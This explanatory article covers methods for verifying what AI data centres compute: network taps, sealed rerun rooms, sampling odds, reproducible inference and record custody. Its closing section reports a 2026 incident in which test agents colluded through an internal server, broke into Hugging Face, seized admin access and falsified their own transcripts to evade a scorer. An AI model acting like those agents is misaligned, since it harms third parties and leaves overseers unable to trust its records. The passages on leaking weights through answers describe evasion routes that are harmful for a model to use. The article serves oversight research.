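At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, the analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model can't estimate the capacity of standard Amazon buildings, which can each house tens of thousands of chips, because they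 have no obvious external fans.

Epoch AI compares images with permits, company statements and known chip numbers where it can. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147. They expect 80 per cent of their estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with an estimated 1,000 chips, that would mean a true number of roughly 700 to 1,400, before allowing for doubt about the type of chip.

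A site with 1,000 chips would probably be too small to attract attention. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database is missing many sites below 100 megawatts, and the operator's site would need only about two megawatts. Analysts can use images to estimate how much computing a site could run, but they can't tell from them what it ran in June, and they often don't know which company uses a building's chips.

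### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues distinguish between declared and undeclared computing, and these methods mostly help with the undeclared kind. Current sensors, power meters and timing puzzles can help check whether the operator used its known chips for work it did not report. Satellite images can help find a hidden data centre. None of these methods can establish that M has the properties for which the regulator approved it, and they provide only weak evidence that work declared as M was M.

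Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each would cover both declared and undeclared use if fully developed, so that one layer could catch what another missed. They differ in how much they need from the operator:

| Layer | How it works | Does it need the operator's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Yes, the operator must use suitable chips |
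| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Yes, for installation and declarations |
| Analog sensors | Sensors check the total amount of computing, while trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | Yes, for installation and declarations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Partly, since regular private contact with staff needs the operator's consent |
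| Staff interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes, for access to staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | No |

The six exclude satellite images because an operator could build underground or underwater. Baker and colleagues treat programs that only distinguish training from inference as a supplement, since many rules allow some kinds of training or inference and forbid others. According to the table, power sensors still require some cooperation from the operator. The operator can't forge the readings of a well-protected sensor, but someone has to let the inspector in to install it. The operator may be reluctant because researchers have used chips' physical emissions to recover models' designs and even their weights.

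### What the sensors could add in June

Suppose the regulator had installed a current sensor on every chip and supervised the recording of M in May. If the operator secretly trained a model on 50 chips, the sensors would probably reveal it. If the operator ran a much larger model than M, the current might look different enough to raise an alarm, though Kimpson did not test this. If it ran a copy of M retrained for a forbidden purpose, the current would probably look almost the same, because the chips would perform the same sequence of operations with different weights.

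The sensors would still be useful alongside hardware attestation, because they can cover all 720,000 chip-hours, including those between attestation checks. Shutting down M and loading something else is not part of the declared work, so a sensor might detect the interruption. But to find out which model ran afterwards, the regulator would need a trustworthy hash from inside the machine, or enough of that model's inputs and outputs to repeat the work elsewhere.

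## How could a monitor work when neither side trusts the other's hardware?

Unlike a power sensor, a record of the text going in and out of the chips can distinguish M from a retrained copy, because different weights will eventually give a different answer to the same question. A verifier with a reliable record could run M on the same inputs and compare the results. However, the record would contain customers' data and trade secrets, so the operator won't hand it over, and the verifier has no reason to accept a version that the operator kept.

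*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper, proposes to get round this by separating the capture of evidence from its evaluation. Its author, Naci Cankaya, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In his design, simple devices on the network cables hash all traffic as it passes. The operator keeps the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes. Later, a sealed group of computers in the operator's building examines a small random sample of the traffic.

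The device that handles secrets should be simple enough to inspect, and the separation keeps it free of the complicated software needed to decide whether a piece of work broke a rule. The separation also lets the verifier apply new software to old records, so an operator that cheats has to guess which tests the verifier might run months later. The paper is a draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out its errors.

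### Two sides that may both cheat

Cankaya considers an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. In the worst case, the operator is a government working with all its domestic companies to do forbidden work in secret. The verifier is another such alliance, which wants to steal the operator's weights, code and training data and might use the inspection to do so. He assumes both have the world's most advanced hacking abilities. For June, suppose the verifier is a treaty partner with its own equipment in the operator's building.

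Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert propaganda campaign. The chips, the model and the power draw would all be as declared, and only the text would reveal the violation. He therefore wants evidence that can identify every forward pass, or run of an input through a model. He thinks totals such as the amount of computing used in training are too coarse for this, though he asks readers whether he is attempting too much. The June claim is less demanding because the verifier only needs to know which model ran.

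### One request, from the cable to the verdict

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable so that it can be recorded or hashed. In Cankaya's design, the chips sit in groups of perhaps a few hundred, and every connection between a group and the outside world passes through a tap. Suppose that a customer sends M a question at noon on 9 June. The capture stage goes as follows:

1. The question enters over the tapped cable and M's answer leaves over the same cable, mixed with file transfers, engineers' logins and other customers' requests.
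2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data. It doesn't interpret the contents or work out where a request begins and ends.
3. The hashes leave over an optical fibre that divides, so the operator and the verifier receive the same ones. Each side records when they arrived.
4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent the verifier nothing else.
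5. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.

These hashes are commitments, like the one the operator handed over on 1 July, but the verifier's device makes them as the traffic passes, and the operator doesn't choose what to include.

Evaluation can wait until September:

1. The verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers the answer from 9 June, and sends its list into the sealed room over a one-way link.
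2. The operator supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the matching parts of the manifest and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
3. At least three sets of machines receive identical copies. One belongs to the operator, one to the verifier and one to a third party. Each rebuilds the request and checks it against the hash.
4. Each set runs the declared model on the question again and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It then checks the rules. For June, this means checking that the weights it used have M's hash.
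5. If all the machines agree, the result leaves the room and both sides receive it. If there is no violation, the result might contain only the hashes that the machines checked.

The process can also stop early. If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check, so deleting a record doesn't help. If the second run gives a different answer, the operator may have misdescribed the work or something may have broken, and the two sides have to investigate. If the two machines' results differ, no result leaves the room. The verifier could set up its machine to cause a mismatch on purpose, as a way to signal a single yes or no about what the machine has read, so the two sides agree in advance how many mismatches they will tolerate.

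### Splitters, one-way links and compared outputs

The design relies on a few optical parts that both sides can inspect. The simplest optical splitter consists of two fibres whose glass cores are fused together, so light entering one fibre leaves through both. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If an inspector needs to take one apart, the operator can swap in a spare and send the original to a laboratory.

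A one-way link, or data diode, carries the verifier's list of hashes into the sealed room. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser, so the room can't reply over that link. The operator also attaches splitters to check that no light travels backwards.

The outgoing link takes more work because each side suspects the other's device. The operator can compare the tap's hashes with its own, but a malicious tap might hide a message in the timing or other properties of the light. The operator therefore adds a forwarding device that converts the signal to electricity and back to new light, then sends it on at times that carry no information. The verifier might suspect this device of changing the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's tap, which compares it with what it sent. Cankaya explains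 in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that this lets the verifier use a processor that only the verifier trusts.

The machines in the sealed room need AI chips to rerun M, and those chips are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Cankaya divides each side's equipment into a simple "instructor" and a fast "executor". The instructor sends the executor the question but not the recorded answer, so a compromised executor can't copy that answer. The instructor then compares the executor's answer with the recorded one.

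The room needs stricter protection than the rest of the site. Cankaya thinks leaks from the operator's servers are tolerable if they are too slow to make secret work worthwhile. But the verifier's programmable machines in the room handle model weights and customers' data, and he warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might hold as few as three racks, so protecting it this strictly is more practical than doing the same for a whole data centre.

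### How many samples are enough?

Let f be the share of captured work that breaks the rules. A randomly chosen sample is clean with probability 1 − f, and k samples are all clean with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 0.1 per cent of the work breaks the rules and the verifier checks 3,000 samples, P is about 95 per cent. Cankaya gives these values:

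| Samples checked | Chance of detection if f is 1% | Chance of detection if f is 0.1% | Largest f consistent with no violations found, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | about 100% | 95.0% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

The formula does not include the total amount of work, so 3,000 samples would give the same assurance about a site a hundred times larger. If each of the 1,000 chips answered ten requests per second, the operator handled about 26 billion requests in June, and 3,000 samples would be one in every 8.6 million.

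Small violations are much harder to catch. In June, 0.1 per cent of requests would be 26 million. An operator that needed only 26,000 forbidden answers, one in a million, would face a 0.3 per cent chance of detection, and the verifier would have to check about three million samples to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Sampling is therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on running another model at scale than a ban on asking a few dangerous questions. Cankaya leaves open how much secret use would matter.

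The formula also rests on three assumptions:

- The taps captured the work. Work that never crosses a tapped cable is not part of f, and no number of samples will find it.
- The samples are random, and the operator can't predict them. The verifier also shouldn't rely entirely on the manifest to choose them. If it checked only the entries labelled as answers to customers, it would miss forbidden work labelled as a file transfer.
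- The check recognises every violation it examines. If it recognised only half of them, the 95 per cent would fall to 78 per cent.

The third assumption is reasonable for checking which model ran, if the machines can reproduce M's answers exactly. Judging whether an answer served a forbidden purpose is harder. Cankaya suggests having AI models inspect the captured text and return a verdict, but notes that they would have to resist text written to manipulate them.

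### Deterring an operator that wants to stay hidden

Cankaya doesn't try to make cheating impossible. He borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, meaning a party that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Such a party should be deterred if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

To deter cheating, the loss from being caught has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95 per cent, but more than 330 times as large if the chance is 0.3 per cent.

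Repetition favours the verifier, because the operator has to avoid detection every month. If 0.01 per cent of the operator's work breaks the rules each month and the verifier checks 3,000 samples a month, the chance of detection is 26 per cent in any one month but 97 per cent over a year.

The operator would also find it hard to interfere with the taps. If it switched one off, the hashes would stop arriving. To hide this, it would have to send convincing false hashes and later produce traffic that matched them. Cankaya acknowledges that an attacker could practise in secret on a copy of the equipment and use only methods that had worked reliably, but argues that each attempt would still have to defeat every layer of protection at once.

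The penalty for being caught is probably the weakest term in the condition, because a treaty partner may be able to do little more than leave the treaty. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might accept almost any penalty. The penalty also shrinks if the operator can plausibly blame a malfunction. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) cites studies of large groups of computers, which found that roughly one processor core in a thousand returns wrong arithmetic without reporting an error. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to measure how often false alarms occur and to agree beforehand how they will investigate a mismatch.

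### What warhead inspectors learned

Arms-control engineers faced a similar problem when they designed instruments to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead. The radiation from a warhead reveals details of its design, so the country that owns it can't let a foreign inspector see the full reading. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a closed device that takes the reading, analyses it and displays only a result such as yes or no. Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

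The host has to certify that such a device is safe and won't reveal secrets. The inspector has to authenticate it, confirming that it works as described and that nobody has tampered with it. These needs conflict because the host could alter the device while certifying it, and the inspector could add something to it while examining it afterwards. Once the device has been near a warhead, the host might refuse to let the inspector take it away, since it could contain secret readings.

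According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust for this purpose, but succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Other researchers have shown how a factory could sabotage a chip by treating the silicon differently, without adding a component or altering the layout. This sabotage is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

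Cankaya concludes that AI researchers should give low priority to building a complex chip that two rival states would both trust. In his design, each side vouches for its own machines, and splitters let it check the other side's output. Digital data is easier to check this way than warheads are, because three machines can receive exactly the same bits and must return exactly the same answer, while two detectors pointed at one warhead would give slightly different readings. The comparison fails if all the machines share a flaw, so they need different suppliers and as little common code as possible.

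By contrast, both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose. Their precautions against sabotage may be enough within one country. The processor could also monitor work that never leaves the chip, which a tap on an outside cable can't. But it has to go into new hardware, whereas Cankaya wants to fit his equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months.

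### Building the tap

Ordinary network taps are an established product. Cankaya reports that the German stock exchange uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. A tap used between rival states also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic and stop the verifier from extracting secrets.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a device, a tap at the boundary between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes the contents of each packet, cleans the parts that software can fill in freely, such as the numbers that identify a connection, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of these numbers must be random for security, but whichever side chose them could use them to send a message. The two sides therefore use a coin-flip protocol, in which each side's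 device commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the tap combines them into one that neither side controlled.

The researchers' simulation, written in Python, processed about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They point out that other engineers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not built the device, so nobody has tested whether its parts work together or resist attack.

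Storage looks affordable. The researchers assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and that the operator stores about 200 bytes per token, because services often wrap every token in a separate message. For 100,000 chips, a year's traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. The 1,000 chips in June would produce about one petabyte, which would fit on 38 drives costing €19,000. These costs exclude backups and the servers that hold the drives, but the format is very wasteful, so compression would reduce the total.

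The two sides also have to decide how much traffic each hash covers. One hash for every packet would fill the verifier's storage, but with one for the whole month, the sealed room would have to repeat a month's work to check it. Hashing very small groups could also reveal the operator's secrets. If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in M's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess likely sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or groups of about 100 packets.

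### Running the work again

The sealed room is most useful if M gives exactly the same answer the second time. Choosing words at random needn't prevent this, because the software generates the random choices from a starting number, or seed, which the operator can record.

Rounding is a harder problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A chip may change the order when it handles more requests at once, and a tiny difference can occasionally change which word the model produces. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) shows the effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers. With PyTorch, a common AI library, repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the number of texts processed together shifted the results by about 0.0000001 at standard precision and 0.0001 at half precision. With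 another program that used very coarse numbers, they shifted by up to 0.03.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that two widely used programs for running language models are also repeatable under fixed conditions, without settings that slow them down. The verifier needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single number. The method doesn't work if the software lets parts of a calculation finish in an unpredictable order.

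Cankaya also wrote software that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, and used it to reproduce results exactly without the original type of chip. The sealed room could therefore use ordinary processors from other suppliers. In his working paper, he calls the software a proof of concept that he has not optimised for speed, and mentions a demonstration on a model with four billion parameters. A much larger model spread across many chips would be a harder test.

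If exact repetition isn't possible, the verifier can accept small differences and limit how much information they could hide. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which studies how to stop someone from smuggling a model's weights out through its answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from that work that someone could still hide about 0.1 bits of information per token, compared with about 17 if nobody checked.

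*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related system. The verifier records commitments to encrypted traffic, and the operator must show that a permitted calculation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The operator could repeat the work in an enclosure the verifier controls, or the verifier could repeat it in one the operator controls. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which would keep the data off the verifier's machines. The researchers have only sketched a plan for a prototype.

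Zero-knowledge proofs are also Cankaya's fallback, because they would make the sealed room unnecessary. They are slow, but sampling keeps the number of proofs small. One system took 803 seconds on a single A100 GPU to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take one GPU about 28 days. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't reproduce a chip's rounding exactly. The two systems for language models that Cankaya describes also require the operator to publish M's architecture.

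### Wiping memory

A tap records data in transit, so it can't show what a chip has stored. Cankaya would optionally add timed memory challenges, similar to Monfared and colleagues' memory test. To wipe a machine, the verifier would fill all its memory and drives with random data. Fast, correct replies to the challenges would then show that no room was left for another model.

The operator might keep some of the data on another server and fetch it when asked. Cankaya estimates that fetching it would take one to two microseconds, compared with about 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds for local memory. He estimates that a carefully tuned connection could reveal the difference, but as far as he knows, nobody has demonstrated this over a data-centre network. Monfared and colleagues tested an easier case, in which the data moved only to the same server's main memory.

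Wiping also interrupts the operator's business. Cankaya expects wiping a whole group of servers to take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives. The engineering company Amodo Design has run initial experiments with wiping for AI verification, which Cankaya describes as early work in progress.

### Traffic that nobody can reproduce

Even if the machines could repeat every one of M's answers, they couldn't repeat everything that crosses the cable, because much of the traffic has nothing to do with running a model. Engineers log in, servers report faults and scheduling software sends instructions. Cankaya wants nearly all outgoing traffic to be explainable by what came in and what the chips were declared to be doing, but he doesn't know how close a working data centre could get. The more traffic the verifier has to accept without explanation, the more room there is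 to send out the results of secret work undetected.

The variation left in M's own answers could matter more. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that at 0.1 bits per token, a fully busy site with 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the 1,000 chips would need more than a year. That would make it hard to steal a large model, but the result of a forbidden job might be only a page of text. Making M's answers exactly repeatable would remove most of this risk, so the rounding experiments matter for the tap as well as for the sealed room.

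### The network inside the building

Chips working on the same model exchange data over a back-end network, which carries far more traffic than the cables to the outside. Cankaya's basic design doesn't tap this network. The operator could therefore run another model inside a group of chips without leaving a record of its calculations, as long as the operator didn't need to send the results out. The fingerprinting device makes secret work less useful but doesn't directly prevent it.

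One remedy is to add up the time and memory the declared work should have used and compare the total with what the chips could have done. Rerunning a sample of the work helps with this and makes a power meter more informative. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that the verifier's machines may differ from the operator's in chip, firmware and cooling, so some uncertainty remains.

Training is harder to monitor because a large run may use a whole cluster, so either the tapped boundary has to surround all of it or the verifier has to tap the back-end network. Cankaya suggests copying random portions of the back-end traffic with optical splitters. Amodo Design is investigating whether splitters work reliably when each optical signal changes 53 to 112 billion times a second.

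### Cost and guards

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of what the monitored hardware costs. These figures are targets, since nobody has built the whole system. His cost estimate for the taps assumes that the traffic is no more than 100 times what customers' requests alone would produce.

The target would be harder to meet at a small site. If the 1,000 chips and their servers cost $40 million, one per cent is $400,000, which would have to cover the taps and at least three independent sets of machines in a guarded room. A site with 100,000 chips might need a room of about the same size, because the number of samples doesn't grow with the site.

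The equipment also needs people to protect it. Cankaya doesn't think that seals or cameras alone can stop a highly capable opponent from tampering with hardware. He wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, and who enters the building and what they touch, plus sensors for signals that might bypass the taps. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen parts. Because the operator might worry that the inspectors would steal its secrets, Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

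Baker and colleagues also say engineers still have to build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Cankaya leaves open how to install the equipment safely, how to power it, and how a tap could raise an alarm that neither side could suppress. These practical problems matter as much as the cryptography, because one unnoticed cable around the taps would let the operator run another model throughout June while all 3,000 samples passed.

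## Who should keep the records, and how is a mismatch settled?

In Cankaya's design, the operator keeps the June traffic and the verifier keeps only hashes of it. A regulator could choose a different custodian. The choice affects who can read the records, what storage costs, how easily an accident destroys them and whether anyone can delete them on purpose. Most proposals use one of four arrangements:

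| Who keeps what | Secrecy | Extra cost | Accidental loss | Deliberate deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator keeps everything | Outsiders see nothing | Almost none | Depends on the operator's backups | The operator can delete records unnoticed |
| The operator keeps the records and an outsider keeps commitments | The outsider sees only hashes | A few megabytes of outside storage | Depends on the operator's backups | The operator can delete records, but the gap shows |
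| An outsider keeps encrypted records and several parties share the key | Holds unless enough key holders collude | A second full copy, plus the key holders | The outside copy survives a fire at the operator's site, but needs enough surviving key shares | The operator can't delete the outside copy, but the outsider can |
| A cloud provider keeps records about its customers | The provider sees bills and usage | Little, because much of the data already exists | Depends on the provider's backups | The customer can't delete records, but the provider can |

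### Commitments outside, records inside

Commitments need little storage. If the operator sent the regulator a new Merkle root every minute in June, the 43,200 roots would take up about 1.4 megabytes. But nobody can rebuild a lost record from its hash, so if the operator deletes the records for 9 June, the regulator can't find out what was in them. Cankaya's design therefore treats a missing record as a failed check.

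That rule is harsh on an honest operator who keeps only one copy. The June traffic would fill about 38 hard drives. If one drive in a hundred fails each year, there is a 32 per cent chance that at least one will fail within a year. With a second copy on separate drives, the chance of losing both copies of anything falls to about 0.4 per cent. A retention rule should therefore require two copies and state how long the operator must keep them. Cankaya says only that the operator stores the records for as long as needed.

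### Dividing the key

An outside custodian can store records it can't read if the operator encrypts them first. The operator then divides the key so that, for example, any three of five parties can recover it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

In a small example, any two of three holders can together recover the key. Suppose the key is 7 (real keys are far longer) and all arithmetic wraps round at 11, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. The operator picks a random number, 4, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. The holders receive f(1) = 0, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 8. Any two of these points fix the line, which gives the key, f(0) = 7. A single point is consistent with every possible key, so one holder learns nothing about the key. To require three holders, the operator uses a curve with an x² term.

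Sending the job log to the custodian is practical because a million short records fit on a memory stick. The full network traffic is about one petabyte, so the operator would have to send the custodian about three gigabits per second throughout June.

The custodian also can't tell whether an encrypted file contains the real log or random data. The key holders could test this by occasionally decrypting the log for a randomly chosen day and comparing it with the commitments. Rival states may find even encrypted off-site storage unacceptable, because a foreign government could keep a copy for decades and read it if the key leaked or someone broke the encryption. Cankaya requires that confidential data never leave the site, encrypted or not.

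### Cloud providers as record keepers

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which therefore already have records about them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use these companies as intermediaries. The companies would keep records, verify customers' claims about their work, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Governments already require banks and airlines to identify their customers, keep records, and refuse some transactions or passengers.

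At a minimum, a cloud provider has billing information and basic technical data about how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to estimate how much computing a job used and to recognise some kinds of work, such as large-scale training. They say a provider can't currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. If the company in the June example rented its 1,000 chips, the provider could confirm the number of chips and the hours of use, and might notice a large training run, but it could not confirm that the model was M.

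The United States had begun to build such a system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers. The Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the order in January 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked it a year later.

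The proposal works best when the cloud provider and the developer are independent of each other, but among the largest AI companies they often aren't. Google and Meta run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues also point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. They argue that a company should not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. That would keep such companies within the law's scope, but Google would still be reporting on itself. A partner that has invested in the developer has a weaker form of the same conflict, because it loses money if the regulator stops the developer's work.

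### How nuclear inspectors share custody

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with divided custody for decades. It inspects civil nuclear plants to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Its model agreement, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, leaves the main records with the plants, which must keep them for at least five years. The state sends the agency reports based on those records. Inspectors can examine the records, take their own measurements, and check that the plant's instruments work and are correctly calibrated.

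The agency adds evidence that the plant doesn't control. Its traditional metal seal closes a loop of wire around an item such as a container lid. Technicians record the unique markings inside each seal before use. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to headquarters, where technicians check the markings against that record, so the plant can't simply fit a replacement. Electronic seals pass light through a fibre-optic loop and log every opening.

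Between visits, the agency leaves cameras and radiation detectors running in enclosures designed to reveal tampering. Modern instruments sign their data, so inspectors can detect a substituted file. Inspectors collect the data on site or, if the state agrees, the instruments send it to the agency encrypted.

To save money, the agency shares some equipment with regional inspectorates such as Euratom, or with the plant itself, but it must be able to reach its own conclusion from it. For example, it might take a signed copy of a detector's signal before the plant's computer processes it, or test the detector with a radioactive source of known strength. A regulator could do the same with the operator's power meter by sealing the case, testing it with a known electrical load and taking its own copy of the reading.

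The agency also expects the books not to balance exactly. It calculates

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 120. It should have 480, but inspectors measure 478.5. That 1.5-kilogram gap is unremarkable if the typical measurement error is one kilogram, but it needs an explanation if the error is 0.2 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reference amount for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb.

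### Who held the evidence about Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, the software store inside OpenAI's research environment, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

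Several organisations held parts of the evidence. OpenAI had the stored message board and the agents' transcripts, which record their actions and reasoning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. A later Hugging Face account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions, which the company reconstructed from logs in an outside code sandbox that the agents had used.

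Comparing these separate records solved the case. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account, so neither company had to rely on the other's word that the break-in had happened.

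The outside records were weaker evidence of the agents' motives. Hugging Face inferred from them that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their exercises. Investigators who could read the agents' reasoning found that about 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand or reach the program that scored them, while roughly 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work.

### What the investigators could check

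Those investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two American non-profits that study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

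OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It let them print 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but their private version had more than 100. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

In their most useful test, the investigators checked the coverage of the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

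OpenAI had earlier declined a broader request because of the time it would take. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, found with a simple search for the board's name. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action and another six to a likely agent or its script. They concluded they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Most of the missing activity came from transcripts that ended early or lost a section when a machine reset.

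This is good evidence that OpenAI had not overlooked a large group of agents. It is weaker evidence against deliberate removal, because OpenAI held both the transcripts and the board. The test would not have detected the deletion of an agent's transcript together with its messages. The investigators saw no sign of such deletion, but they also relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts it supplied were complete and unredacted.

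The agents had falsified some records. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they learned to intercept their own commands. At first they could add false text to a command's result. Later they could replace the command, so that the transcript showed one instruction while the machine carried out another. The investigators found 96 cases, in about 7 per cent of transcripts. All were small experiments, but the first search for deception had missed them. Commitments would not have exposed these entries because they were false when first recorded.

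Several other gaps remained:

- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By the day before, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had changed or deleted messages.
- OpenAI had switched to an empty copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which it said erased the earlier messages. Its technical report says that it preserved the old system's storage. Both statements can be true, but the investigators saw no messages and only one transcript from before the switch.
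- OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the hacking, so the investigators couldn't test how it behaved.
- Most transcripts ran to enormous lengths, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not exclude that it had lied.

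Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, where a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* was posted, objected to the terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Both judgements seem fair to me. OpenAI gave outsiders far more than a letter while its own inquiry was still running. But it could have stopped at 285 transcripts, because no rule required it to supply the rest.

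### When a check fails

Wijk and colleagues found innocent causes for many of the gaps in OpenAI's records, and a regulator checking June would meet similar ones. Cankaya gives three possible causes of a failed hash: an attempt to cheat, a stray particle that flips a bit in memory, or checking software that misjudges an unusual case. If the regulator treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. The procedure that Cankaya wants agreed beforehand would therefore go through stages of disclosure until it reached a finding of error or malice, but he leaves the stages open. For June they might be:

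1. Within a day, the operator repeats the check with its second copy on a different machine. Most disk faults and flipped bits should disappear here, and the regulator learns no secrets.
2. Within a week, the operator hands over the error logs for the chip and drives concerned. The regulator checks more records from the same chip and the same day. A faulty chip will probably show errors in other work too.
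3. Within a month, an examiner whom both sides accept reads the disputed record in the sealed room and reports only the cause.
4. Inspectors then visit the site, examine the hardware and question staff.
5. After 90 days, a failure that nobody has explained counts against the operator.

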